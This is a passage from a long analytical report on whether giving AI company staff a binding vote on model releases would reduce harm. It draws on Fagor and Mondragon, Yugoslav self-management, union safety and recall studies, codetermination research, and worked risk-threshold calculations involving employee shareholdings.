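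The executives who made the final decision answered to cooperatives whose money was at risk but whose own factories would stay open. Fagor's members had been unable to close a single plant. An AI company might also find it easier to withdraw a failing model if some of the people deciding had not spent two years building it.

### Did member control delay the response?

It very probably did. By 2012 Fagor made 32 percent of its output in regions with low labour costs, compared with 50 percent at Bosch and 62 percent at Electrolux. Fagor's share was lower partly because its voting members worked in the expensive plants. The social council member's admission is especially persuasive because the member was blaming their own side.

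Most of the other testimony comes from people with something to defend. Fifteen of the 30 interviewees were senior executives, only six were ordinary worker-members, and all of them spoke after the collapse. Managers who had proposed the Brandt purchase had good reason to stress how badly the members governed. Some of Fagor's troubles also had little to do with votes on strategy. Interviewees complained of absenteeism and the hiring of relatives, and *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos*, from the University of the Basque Country, describes research on how job security affected absenteeism.

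The delay may not have caused the company's closure. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa conclude that market conditions were largely responsible, and point out that appliance makers across the European Union shed 18,000 jobs between 2008 and 2012. Conventional firms also go bankrupt after buying rivals with borrowed money, and people don't usually take this as proof that shareholders should lose their votes.

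Fagor had also survived the crises of the 1970s and 1980s with the same voting rules, but outsiders could step in then. During the 1983 crisis, the president of Ularco, Fagor's regional group, called for replacing three of Fagor's four top managers and every plant manager. The group's bank also replaced managers in failing cooperatives until it gave up that role in the 1990s. Fagor was by then far larger and more complicated, so the loss of outside supervision may not be the whole explanation, but it seems at least as important as the assembly.

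The rescue funds may have made matters worse. Some critics think the steady help led members to believe the company was in no great danger.

Fagor's managers said they had held back plans they expected members to refuse, which observers of the Yugoslav councils had no way to record. A binding vote can therefore have a large effect without anyone casting a ballot. At an AI company, executives might drop a risky release because they expected staff to refuse it, or avoid proposing a long hold because it would cost staff a lot of money.

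### The 1974 strike and Kasmir's criticism

In 1974 workers at Ulgor, as Fagor Electrodomésticos was then called, went on strike over pay against managers whom their own elected council had appointed. The cooperative expelled the strike leaders, and the general assembly upheld the expulsions. The cooperative took them back several years later.

Workers at Mayc, a private firm in the same town, also struck that year. The firm fired some of them, but they got their jobs back about six weeks after the strike began, and the strikers won a pay rise and equal pay for women. At Ulgor, giving each member one vote had not protected the strikers from the majority. A staff vote might also fail to protect an employee who objected to a popular release, so objectors would still need separate protection against dismissal.

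In *The Myth of Mondragon*, the anthropologist Kasmir (1996) draws on 18 months of fieldwork around 1990 to compare the company Mayc with Fagor Clima, a cooperative that made water heaters. When Mayc's management wanted to add a second shift, the elected workers' council hired lawyers and engineers and designed a new assembly-line layout that would make the shift unnecessary. The council lost at first, but the company adopted its plan in 1992–93. At Clima, members had a formal right to take part in planning, but their social council had little time, received more complex information than it could absorb, and had no access to outside professionals. When consultants came to raise productivity, the workers agreed among themselves to report the output expected of them and to work no faster.

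Kasmir also left 100 questionnaires at each firm and got back 58 from Clima and 36 from Mayc. The table shows how many people answered yes.

| Question | Clima, manual workers (27) | Mayc, manual workers (24) | Clima, managers and technicians (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you work as if the firm were yours? | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Do you feel part of the firm? | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| Does your elected council have real power to improve conditions? | 7 | 8 | 14 |

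Clima's manual workers legally owned their firm but, unlike its managers, felt scarcely more like owners than a private company's employees did. Workers complained that managers kept telling them they were all equals, and one said of private firms, "At least there they don't pretend that there is equality."

The samples are tiny and were not random, as Kasmir acknowledges. Nearly a quarter of the Clima respondents had worked there for a year or less. Mayc may also have had an unusually determined council. Despite their complaints, only six Clima respondents said they would rather work in a private firm.

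*Mondragon's Third Way* (Global Dialogue, 2016), by researchers who study cooperatives, replies to a later article by Kasmir. It disputes the common argument that a cooperative facing competition must either fail or become an ordinary capitalist firm. Because Mondragon is clearly not failing, the reply argues, critics try to show that it has degenerated into such a firm, usually by pointing to its temporary workers. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a cooperative can keep its democratic rules and still leave shop-floor workers with little control over their day.

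Fagor's collapse offers more awkward evidence. Executives there complained that the social council had too much power and could stop projects, and one thought the council's leader had really run the company for about 25 years. Kasmir studied a different workplace, Clima, nearly two decades before Fagor's last crisis, but the two accounts are fairly consistent. As in Yugoslavia, members could block a threat to their pay or jobs but seldom had the means to develop their own plan.

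Mayc's council had no formal right to plan production, yet it produced a better plan because it could hire its own engineers. This is the most useful detail for an AI company, where independent testers alone might give staff more influence than a vote on releases alone.

### Workers without a vote

In 1989 Fagor took over a Spanish competitor, Fabrelec, and offered Fabrelec's 790 employees membership. It did not make that offer to workers at the foreign firms it bought later. By 2006 Fagor had 10,543 employees in six countries, and only about 3,000 of them could vote in the assembly. Most of its sales staff had no vote either.

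The voters bore some of the job losses themselves. Employment at the plants in Mondragón fell by 53 percent between 2005 and 2012, while the figures in Arando and Arenaza Bengoa imply a fall of about 39 percent in the rest of the company. But members were far better protected, because they could move to another cooperative or retire early with help from LagunAro. When Fagor closed, the group opened an office to find a solution for each of the 1,895 remaining worker-members. Workers at the French and Polish subsidiaries had no such claim on the other cooperatives.

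Temporary workers inside the cooperatives also fared worse. In 1989, a Fagor factory that made washing machines and stoves employed 400 people, a third of its workforce, on temporary contracts. At Clima, Kasmir found that temporary workers got the most repetitive and unpleasant jobs, and some complained that members behaved like "little bosses". Cooperative democracy did not create the practice, since state subsidies encouraged all firms to hire on short contracts. At Mayc, however, temporary workers felt their colleagues accepted them, and local unions sometimes fought the misuse of such contracts.

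Members could be generous to people outside their own cooperative. Those who took pay cuts for Fagor were helping another firm, and 31 of the 58 Clima respondents had at some time joined a strike in support of other workers. But the largest sacrifices were for fellow members of the Mondragon group. The people an AI model might harm would be strangers to the staff voting on it, not fellow members, though the staff would not be competing with them for jobs, as Mondragon's members sometimes were with temporary workers.

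An AI company would also have to decide whether contractors who label data or test models for dangerous behaviour get a vote. Fagor's members could admit new members but kept most of its foreign workforce out, so if an AI company limited the vote at first, its first voters might be reluctant to extend it.

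## Whether worker say reduces harm: injuries, pollution and faulty products

Studies comparing workplaces where employees have more or less power suggest that unions can make dangerous work safer for the people who do it. The best evidence comes from American coal mining, where unionised mines had about a quarter fewer serious injuries than non-union ones. The results for people outside the firm are mixed. German factories with works councils invest more often in reducing local pollution, but unionised American companies recall more products.

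Like a factory's neighbours and customers, most of the people an AI model might hurt are outside the firm and have no vote in it. Evidence about pollution and faulty products therefore matters more for a release vote than evidence about workers' own safety.

Nearly all of this research concerns unions, safety committees and works councils, which have less power than the members of a Mondragon cooperative. Only a few studies cover firms close to self-management, mostly worker-owned plywood mills, and they measure injuries to workers. Unlike the histories of Yugoslavia and Mondragon, though, this research counts actual harm.

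### Serious injuries in coal mines

A unionised workplace can record more injuries than others even if the union doesn't make it more dangerous. People in hazardous jobs have more reason to form a union, so unions tend to form where injuries are already common (selection bias). A miner protected by a union is also more likely to report a bad back than one who fears being fired (reporting bias). Studies of American coal mines in the 1970s and 1980s generally found either more injuries at unionised mines or no difference.

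*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) dealt with much of the reporting problem by sorting injuries by how easily they go unrecorded. "Traumatic" injuries such as amputations, fractures and burns are hard to hide or dispute. Damage from years of repetitive movement is harder to verify and often depends on the miner's own account. The study covered 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union at some point. It adjusted for hours worked and for each mine's size, age, location, productivity, mining method and recent safety record.

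| Type of injury | Unionised mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, including deaths | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

Unionised mines compare better with non-union mines on injuries that are harder to hide. We would expect this if miners in unionised mines suffered fewer serious injuries but reported more of the minor ones. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died in the whole period, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 29 to 83 percent. For traumatic injuries, the range is 14 to 32 percent.

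The union's safety committees inspected mines, accompanied government inspectors, trained miners and could in extreme cases shut down a hazardous section. The reduction in traumatic injuries was clearest in the largest quarter of mines, at about 30 percent, while the smaller half showed no reliable improvement. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may have struggled to keep a committee active. At Mayc, the private firm near Mondragon, workers' influence likewise depended on having experts who worked for them.

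Between 1993 and 1998, unionised mines had only about 8 percent fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, a difference that could be due to chance. From 1999 on, they had more than 30 percent fewer. The union had campaigned for safety since 1890, which suggests that either having a union was not enough by itself to produce the improvement, or earlier researchers lacked the data to find it.

The comparison has weaknesses. Union miners were older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 against 45.5 for other miners, and may have been better paid and more experienced. Too few mines gained or lost a union for a good before-and-after comparison, and more than half of those that did went through another upheaval at about the same time. Owners who spend little on safety might also be better at keeping unions out, which would make unions seem to improve safety more than they do. Morantz knew of no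 research confirming this, and most earlier work suggests that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise.

Reporting bias would be a problem at AI companies too. A company whose staff can object without fear will probably record more safety concerns than one whose staff keep quiet, so outsiders could easily mistake it for the more dangerous one. Anyone testing whether a staff vote improves safety would need to count something harder to hide, such as confirmed harm to users.

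### British safety committees

British regulators and trade unions have often claimed that union safety committees cut injuries by half. The claim comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used a 1990 survey of 432 private manufacturing workplaces. *The Union Effect*, published by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, cites this research as part of a "wealth of evidence" that unions improve safety.

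Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis using the same survey and got very different estimates. The table gives both sets, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Who deals with safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
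| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The two analyses disagree mostly about workplaces that left safety to management. The original estimate for these workplaces was twice the British manufacturing average of 5.3. In the re-analysis, the safety committees in the table made no statistically significant difference. Even in the original analysis, committees with no union-chosen members did nearly as well as those with only union-chosen members, so the results did not show that unions made the difference.

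The original model had 42 variables for 432 workplaces, and some categories contained only a few workplaces. Classifying a few workplaces differently could therefore change the results greatly.

Nichols and colleagues then used a simpler model to compare management alone with all forms of worker representation combined. The estimated injury rates were 3.4 per 1,000 under management alone and 2.9 with representation, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, which defined injuries more broadly, the rate with representation was only 0.7 below a base of 16.3, and this difference could easily have been due to chance.

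Selection bias may have hidden a larger benefit. In 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a safety committee, and accidents may be one reason workers join unions, so more dangerous workplaces may have been more likely to have committees. When Nichols and colleagues used pay data to adjust the 1998 figures for this bias, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with worker representation and 36 without. The adjustment works only if pay is not otherwise linked to injuries, which is doubtful because employers sometimes pay more for dangerous work.

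Other studies of the same surveys produced conflicting results. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions are drawn to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Nichols and colleagues object that this analysis used only a fraction of the available cases. They also describe work by Fenn and Ashby that found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had representation. Later research by Robinson and Smallman, quoted in *Cooperation or resistance?*, found fewer injuries where workers participated more.

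Nichols and colleagues conclude that safety should not be left to management alone, but that the surveys cannot show which kind of committee works best. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than their evidence supports, since two of their three broad comparisons were not statistically significant. A staff vote on releases would also be hard to evaluate, because more than 400 factories were too few to settle a question about ordinary injuries, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

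### Injuries in worker-owned firms

Worker cooperatives offer one test of whether a vote in the firm makes people safer. *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production* (Grunberg, 1986) compared ten plywood cooperatives in the Pacific Northwest of the United States with four conventional firms and found that the cooperatives recorded more accidents. Grunberg attributed this to the cooperatives' tendency to over-report accidents and the conventional firms' tendency to under-report them.

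Ten years later, Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996) surveyed 1,285 workers in the wood products industry for a larger study, *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*. The workers came from cooperatives, unionised firms, non-union firms and companies with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), an American scheme that holds company shares on behalf of staff. The cooperatives and ESOP companies did no better than the conventional firms on the safety measures, and they did worse on some.

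Asking workers avoids relying on what managers record, although people in a cooperative may still have a different idea of what counts as an accident. The researchers found the results disappointing for supporters of employee ownership. They pointed to the firms' precarious finances and concluded that owning a vulnerable business might itself be hazardous for workers. Worker-owners whose mill is close to failing have a reason to put up with worn-out machinery.

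This comes closest to testing whether self-management reduces physical harm, and the result is discouraging, because these workers had a strong reason to protect themselves. But it covers one declining industry, and healthy cooperatives might do better. Kardas (1997), in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, replied that researchers should not assume that employee ownership means a high level of participation. That objection is fair for the ESOP companies, whose workers may own shares without having much control, but weaker for the cooperatives.

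Newer research is more favourable to employee ownership. A brief from the Rutgers Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) gives preliminary evidence that workplaces with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) have fewer safety incidents, and that injuries and illnesses fall around two years after a company adopts one. Companies may make other improvements when they adopt an ESOP, so the plan may not be the cause. AI company staff who hold shares but have no vote on releases are more like these workers than like members of a cooperative.

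### Seats on the board

Codetermination laws provide some of the best natural experiments in worker power because they apply to some firms but not to otherwise similar ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares German stock corporations founded shortly before and after a reform of August 1994. The older corporations had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers, while smaller corporations founded after the reform did not. Worker representation had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment in buildings and equipment.

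*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity and firms' chances of survival rose slightly. Job security, health and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved a little at most, and workers were no less likely to quit.

The effects are small, possibly because the laws give workers little authority. Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer offer this explanation in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review of the research. They add that countries with such laws tend to have much informal consultation anyway, so a formal right changes less than it might elsewhere. Workers with a third of the board seats can lose every vote, so these results are poor evidence about a staff veto. But the results do suggest that a single staff representative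 on an AI company's board, as the Brookings commentary proposes, would probably make little difference to releases.

The evidence on German works councils is a little more encouraging. Jirjahn, Mohrenweiser and Smith, in *Works Councils and Workplace Health Promotion in Germany*, found that establishments with a council were more likely to go beyond what the law required for workers' health. The finding concerns what employers offered, so it doesn't show that their workers were healthier.

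### Pollution near the factory

Factory workers often live near the factory, so its pollution reaches their families too, while the owners may live elsewhere or can afford a house upwind. Askildsen, Jirjahn and Smith (2002), in *Works Councils and Environmental Investment*, therefore expected works councils to press for less local pollution. They did not expect workers to care more than managers about product safety or greenhouse gases, which affect people over a much wider area. Senior managers might care more about these because of the company's reputation.

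One study used a survey of manufacturing plants in the German state of Lower Saxony to test whether plants with works councils do more to protect the environment. Interviewers questioned an owner or senior manager at 1,025 plants in 1994, but only 709 still took part by 1997. Plants with a works council were significantly more likely to invest in cleaner production processes, pollution controls added after production, waste management and environmental training for staff. They were not significantly more likely to introduce environmentally friendly products.

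Similarly, plants with a larger share of manual workers tended to invest more often in reducing local pollution but less often in greener products. Both results fit the idea that people use their influence first against nearby dangers.

About one council in six took an active part in environmental decisions, and these councils had a considerably stronger effect than the rest. The law gave councils no explicit rights over the environment, but they could trade consent on other subjects for influence over these decisions. Councils had no detectable positive effect where managers thought that employee involvement led to bad decisions, although there were few such plants.

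The survey recorded whether a plant invested in the environment, but not how much it spent or whether pollution fell. Well-run plants might also be more likely to have a council and to make such investments. The researchers adjusted for size, industry, technology and other characteristics, but their method assumes that any remaining differences between plants are unrelated to having a council.

American research on toxic waste shows that workers and neighbours can want different things. Treating or recycling the waste keeps it out of the air and water but can endanger the workers who handle it. Schauf and Schoonjans, in *Better safe than sorry*, examined American sites between 1991 and 2020, comparing those where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. Because such sites should otherwise be much alike, this comes closer to an experiment than comparing all union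 and non-union sites.

Unionisation reduced the total amount of waste that the sites recycled, treated or burned for energy. This probably protected workers from dangerous tasks, but it may have harmed people living nearby. Less treatment doesn't necessarily mean more pollution, however, because a site may be producing less waste.

Other studies link unions to environmental protection. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Do employees' voices matter?*, found that unionised firms invested more in environmental protection, though they may have spent more partly because they polluted more. The sociologist Vachon, summarising research with Allen Hyde, reports that countries with more union members have lower greenhouse gas emissions after adjusting for other differences, especially where unions have "a formal seat at the table". But national unions can lobby for laws that bind every employer,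 which is quite different from one company's staff accepting a cost that its competitors avoid.

### Recalled products and defective tyres

A product recall is the closest of these measures to an unsafe release, since the company has sold something it should have held back or fixed. Kini, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures*, found that unionised American firms had more recalls than others, and that recalls were more frequent where a larger share of the workforce belonged to a union. The pattern also held among individual factories, for recalls that the researchers could trace to a factory. They also used close union elections to help separate the effect of unions from other differences between firms.

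The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Labor Unions Reduce Product Quality* (2022), praised the study for its relatively objective measure. The study used thousands of recalls across many industries, involving the American regulators for food and drugs, consumer products and road vehicles. Recalls are better evidence of quality than a company's opinion of its own products.

They may still suffer from something like reporting bias. A recall happens only after someone finds a defect and the company or a regulator acts on it. Employees protected by a union may be more willing to report faults, so some of the additional recalls may reflect defects that a non-union firm would have left on the market. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a higher number of recalls does not necessarily mean more injured customers.

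The best-known case of labour relations harming customers is that of Bridgestone/Firestone's tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, where workers went on a long strike in the mid-1990s and the company hired permanent replacements. In *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas compared tyre failures by factory, year of production and age of tyre. Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed significantly more often than those made there before or afterwards, or at other plants.

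Inexperienced replacements cannot fully explain the defects, which were especially common in tyres made in early 1994, when the company had demanded wage concessions but the strike had not yet begun. Defects were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when many replacements worked alongside returning strikers. Resentful or distracted employees may have done worse work even without meaning to harm anyone.

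This evidence comes from one plant and one dispute, so something else may have gone wrong there at the same time. Several sources of data and the comparison with other plants make coincidence less likely. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Strikes hurt product safety*, Krueger suggested that a "Made during a strike" stamp on products would be useful to consumers.

The tyre case shows that a bitter conflict inside a firm can lead to injuries outside it. It does not show that giving workers more power makes products more dangerous, because the company was imposing concessions on its workers at the time. An AI company that gave its staff a vote and then fought them over the result might end up with worse testing than if it had never offered one.

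### Protecting workers at other people's expense

A comparison of miners with tyre buyers also compares different companies. In *The power of the people*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2024) studied both kinds of harm in the same companies. They used 312 close union elections at large listed American firms between 2002 and 2021, along with ratings of how each company treated its employees and the outside world.

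After a narrow union victory, companies' ratings improved on things that mainly benefit employees, such as health and safety, but got worse on emissions, community involvement and responsibility towards customers. On the most cautious estimates, a union victory improved the yearly change in a company's diversity score by about 17 percentage points and worsened the yearly change in its emissions score by about 6. The effects were larger where unions had more bargaining power, and some were larger where companies were short of money.

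Heitz and colleagues describe a programme at the hotel chain Marriott that encouraged guests to skip daily room cleaning to help the environment. The programme also cut housekeepers' hours and pay, and when 8,300 unionised housekeepers went on strike in 2018, their union demanded an end to it. The housekeepers had a good case, since they were losing income because of the company's environmental policy, but ending the programme would have been worse for the environment.

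The ratings are a weak measure because they depend on what an agency asks and how it adds up the answers. *Labor unions and corporate social responsibility* (Ertugrul and Marciukaityte, 2021) used a different agency's scores and found that unionisation lowered ratings for the treatment of employees as well. Both studies found that outsiders lose, but they differ on whether employees gain, so the two agencies may be measuring different things.

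Heitz and colleagues therefore also looked at actual injuries and emissions. After a union victory, injury rates fell by about 25 percent compared with companies where the union lost, while carbon dioxide emissions rose by 59 percent and sulphur oxides by 124 percent. The samples were tiny, with only 36 observations for sulphur oxides. A narrow vote at one workplace is very unlikely to more than double a large company's sulphur emissions within a year, so the sizes of the results are not believable, though their direction may be right.

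The conflict between employees and outsiders may also ease over time. Boodoo found in *The influence of Unions on Companies' CSR profiles* that companies dealing with unions at first provided more for employees at the expense of outside programmes, but with experience managed to provide for both. A staff vote could follow the same pattern, although a dangerous release in the first few years might do damage that later experience could not repair.

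Worker power has helped outsiders most reliably when the same danger threatened workers too, as with smoke that drifts over the whole town. It has helped least when protecting outsiders meant more risk or less pay for workers. Holding back an AI model could easily fall into the second group, because staff might lose money while most of the people protected would be strangers.

Miners could lose their lives, so their *H*, the personal loss if something went wrong, was much larger than their managers'. They also worked underground every day and could notice a bad roof or a gas leak early, so they could better estimate *p*, the probability of harm. The coal figures do not show how much each advantage contributed. Staff who test AI models may well know the dangers as the miners did, but they would bear only a tiny part of the loss if a released model helped someone start an epidemic.

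The Lower Saxony survey suggests that workers' self-interest matters a good deal, since plants with a council were more likely to invest in reducing local pollution but not significantly more likely to introduce greener products. If AI staff behaved similarly, their vote would be most useful against dangers that affect them first, such as an AI agent that leaks their personal data or damages the company's computers. But those dangers can arise while a model is still in internal use, which a release vote would not cover.

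## What staff stand to gain or lose from a release

Engineers and researchers at the leading AI companies usually own company shares, which a successful release can make more valuable. Relative to their wealth, they can have as much reason as the chief executive to release a risky model. Having less money than the executives makes them more cautious only if they also care about something besides money, because such a concern has more influence on someone with less to gain.

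Economists have studied the interests of workers who run their own firms since the 1950s, with Yugoslavia as their main example.

### Ward's model of the worker-run firm

The standard model comes from the American economist Benjamin Ward. In economic theory, a conventional firm maximises its total profit. The firm in Ward's *The Firm in Illyria* (1958, reprinted 1977) instead maximises the income of each worker:

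*y* = (*pQ* − *rK*) / *L*

Here *y* is income per worker, *p* the price of the product, *Q* the quantity sold, *r* the yearly cost of each unit of capital, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers.

Suppose a firm makes machines and pays $5 million a year for its factory. Each additional worker adds slightly less output than the last.

| Workers | Machines made per year | Income per worker at a price of $1,000 | Income per worker at a price of $1,250 |
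|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,000 | $46,875 | $78,125 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| 144 | 12,000 | $48,611 | $69,444 |

At the lower price, the workers do best with 100 members. If the price rises to $1,250, they would do better with 64, so higher demand gives them a reason to shrink the firm. Having many members helps spread the cost of the factory, but that cost matters less when the price is high, and the members would rather divide the revenue among fewer people. A conventional firm paying a wage of $50,000 would grow instead, because going from 100 workers to 144 would add $2.5 million in sales and only $2.2 million in wages.

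A release decision is simpler than a hiring decision because the number of people sharing the income, *L*, stays the same, at least at first. While *L* is fixed, the choice that gives each worker the highest income also gives a conventional owner the highest profit. Harm to outsiders affects neither calculation unless the firm has to pay for it. On Ward's assumptions, a self-managed AI company would therefore release the same models as a conventional one.

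Real Yugoslav firms did not follow the traditional model closely. Prasnikar, Svejnar and Mihaljek (1994), in *Behavior of Participatory Firms in Yugoslavia*, tested it on data from individual firms in the 1970s and 1980s. They used a broader model in which workers, managers and the government could all influence decisions, and which included the traditional model as a special case (Prasnikar, Svejnar and colleagues, 1993, the working-paper version). The traditional model was not enough to explain the firms' behavior. The firms gave weight to jobs as well as wages, and a change in the price of their product had no statistically significant effect on how many people they employed.

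In a 1983 book on Yugoslav self-management, the economist Saul Estrin found more support for Ward's model in pay. Earnings differed widely between industries after the market reforms of the 1960s, which fits the model because members of a prosperous firm have little reason to admit newcomers who would reduce their share.

So worker-run firms were less selfish than Ward assumed, although they may have protected jobs partly because of the government. They mostly protected colleagues, as at Fagor, where managers never even asked members to close the refrigerator plant. Concern for a colleague's job does not imply much concern for strangers a product might harm.

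### The horizon problem

Yugoslav workers managed their enterprises but could not sell them. The enterprises were legally social property, which Prašnikar, Domadenik and Koman describe as "the property of all and none". A worker who retired or changed jobs left with no share of the firm's assets. Economists such as Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich argued that workers would therefore undervalue any investment that paid off after they left. This became known as the horizon problem.

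Suppose new equipment costs each worker $1,000 in lost income and then adds $150 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, a worker who stays all 20 years gets back $3,000. A worker who plans to leave after five years would get back only $750, and so has a reason to vote against the equipment even though it is a good investment for the firm.

Yugoslavia is a poor test of this prediction because its government influenced so much of the investment there. The problem also depends on who owns the assets. David Ellerman, in a 1986 article collected in *The Economics of Worker Cooperatives*, blames the form of ownership rather than worker control itself. Mondragon partly solves the problem with personal capital accounts, which let departing members withdraw profits that the firm kept and invested.

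Shares that staff can sell solve it more fully, since buyers will pay now for profits they expect later. But they create a similar problem with harm, because a release may raise the share price within days while the damage may take years to appear. An employee who sells before then keeps the gain and leaves the loss to the buyer. The price would already reflect the danger if investors knew about it, but they have not seen the internal test results. American law forbids staff to trade on important information that the public lacks, but it does not make them hold their shares until it is clear whether the release was safe.

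### Why an employee and an executive can have the same threshold

The release threshold given earlier was *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the gain from a harmless release and *H* the loss from serious harm. When the gain is much smaller than the loss, this is nearly the same as *B*/*H*, which is easier to work with. Since *p* is a price in Ward's formula, let *q* be the probability of serious harm. The voter prefers to release when

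*B* > *qH*, or equivalently *q* < *B*/*H*.

Suppose a release would raise the company's share price by 5 percent, while a disaster would make the shares worthless. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Who | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with $2 million in shares | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| Executive with $1 billion in shares | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
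| Society | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% |

The executive has 500 times as much to gain as the employee and 500 times as much to lose, so the ratio of possible gain to possible loss is the same for both. As the Brookings commentary says, staff have less incentive, in dollars, to raise the share price, but that does not mean they would accept less risk.

If the probability of disaster is 1 percent, the employee can expect to gain $100,000 and lose $20,000, and so votes to release. Society can expect to gain $1 billion and lose $10 billion, so it would be better off if the company held the model back. Employees like this one would therefore vote to confirm the executive's mistake.

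The private thresholds are so much higher than society's because shareholders can lose only what they own, however large the damage. How much this gap matters depends on the model's public benefits, which are hard to estimate. If society stood to gain $50 billion instead of $1 billion, its threshold would also be 5 percent, and voters who cared only about their shares would happen to make the right decision.

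### What moves the threshold

The next table also uses invented figures and changes one thing about the employee's position at a time. "Moral concern" means that the employee would mind a disaster as much as losing another $10 million.

| Situation | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with $2 million in shares | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| Same employee, with a 60% chance of selling before the harm appears | $100,000 | $800,000 on average | 12.5% |
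| No shares, a $10,000 launch bonus, and the loss of six months' pay if the company fails | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| No shares and no bonus | $0 | $200,000 | 0% |
| $2 million in shares, with moral concern | $100,000 | $12 million | 0.8% |
| Same employee after selling 90% of the shares and keeping the cash | $10,000 | $10.2 million | 0.1% |
| Executive with $1 billion in shares and the same moral concern | $50 million | $1.01 billion | 5% |

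Paying staff a salary without shares does not guarantee caution. Salaried staff have less to gain from a release but also less to lose, so a modest launch bonus can restore their original risk threshold. Without a bonus, the threshold falls to zero and an employee would hold back a model over even the slightest risk, which would cause many needless holds. In practice, few employees would have nothing to gain from a release, because a company that never releases anything cannot go on paying them.

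Moral concern is the best argument for a staff vote. Moral concern valued at $10 million lowers the employee's threshold from 5 percent to 0.8 percent but hardly changes the executive's. An executive would need to feel about 500 times as much concern, measured in money, to be equally cautious. Some executives may feel that much, particularly if the public would blame them rather than an unknown engineer for the disaster.

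Staff can also have moral reasons to favour release. Someone who expects a model to speed up the search for a cancer drug has more to gain than a higher share price, and may vote to release it despite a risk that a colleague would not accept.

People also dislike risk itself, especially when most of their money is in one place. A common way to model this is to treat every halving of a person's wealth as equally bad, whether they start with $2 million or $2 billion. Then an employee with half their wealth in the company has a threshold of 3.4 percent, and one with 90 percent of it there has a threshold of 1.9 percent. An executive with the same share of their wealth in the company would have the same threshold. The model probably understates the difference between them, because an executive left with a tenth of a billion dollars is still rich, unlike an employee left with a tenth of $2 million.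 But even 1.9 percent is 19 times society's threshold in the first example.

Making the company liable for the damage would not add to shareholders' losses in these examples, because their shares are already worthless after a disaster. Making employees personally liable would increase their losses, but only up to what they own, and companies often insure or compensate staff against such claims. Personal liability might work better for executives, who own more.

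Voters' fear for their own lives matters only for the very worst disasters, because even an epidemic that killed 10,000 people would very probably spare any particular engineer. If a model could kill most of humanity, voters and executives alike would have reason to fear for themselves and their families. Among voters, that fear could lower the threshold at least as much as the moral concern in the table.

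### How AI companies pay their staff

AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares or in options to buy them, which vest (become the employee's property) in stages over several years. Someone who quits or loses their job usually gives up whatever has not vested. This gives staff one reason to keep quiet about a risky release, regardless of how the vote would affect the share price.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. The typical employee has much less, because at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more and the seven co-founders hold about $19.9 billion each. If the total includes the founders, everyone else averages about $18 million.

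These holdings are too large for moral concern to dominate. An employee with $44 million in shares and the same $10 million of moral concern as before has a threshold of 4.1 percent. With $18 million in shares, the threshold is 3.2 percent, still much closer to the executive's 5 percent than to society's 0.1 percent. Staff might feel more concern than that if the company selects for it, and according to Fore, Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money.

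A price movement of 5 percent is ordinary for such a company. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 8.5 percent the next (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). An employee with the average holding lost more than $4 million on paper that second day.

Most of this wealth was still on paper. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company announced its 2026 earnings. Many would have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their holdings, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If staff had voted on the pause in new releases that Anthropic announced on November 30, those who could not yet sell would have had a reason to avoid any disaster before the spring, but also a reason to oppose a pause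 that might keep the share price down until then.

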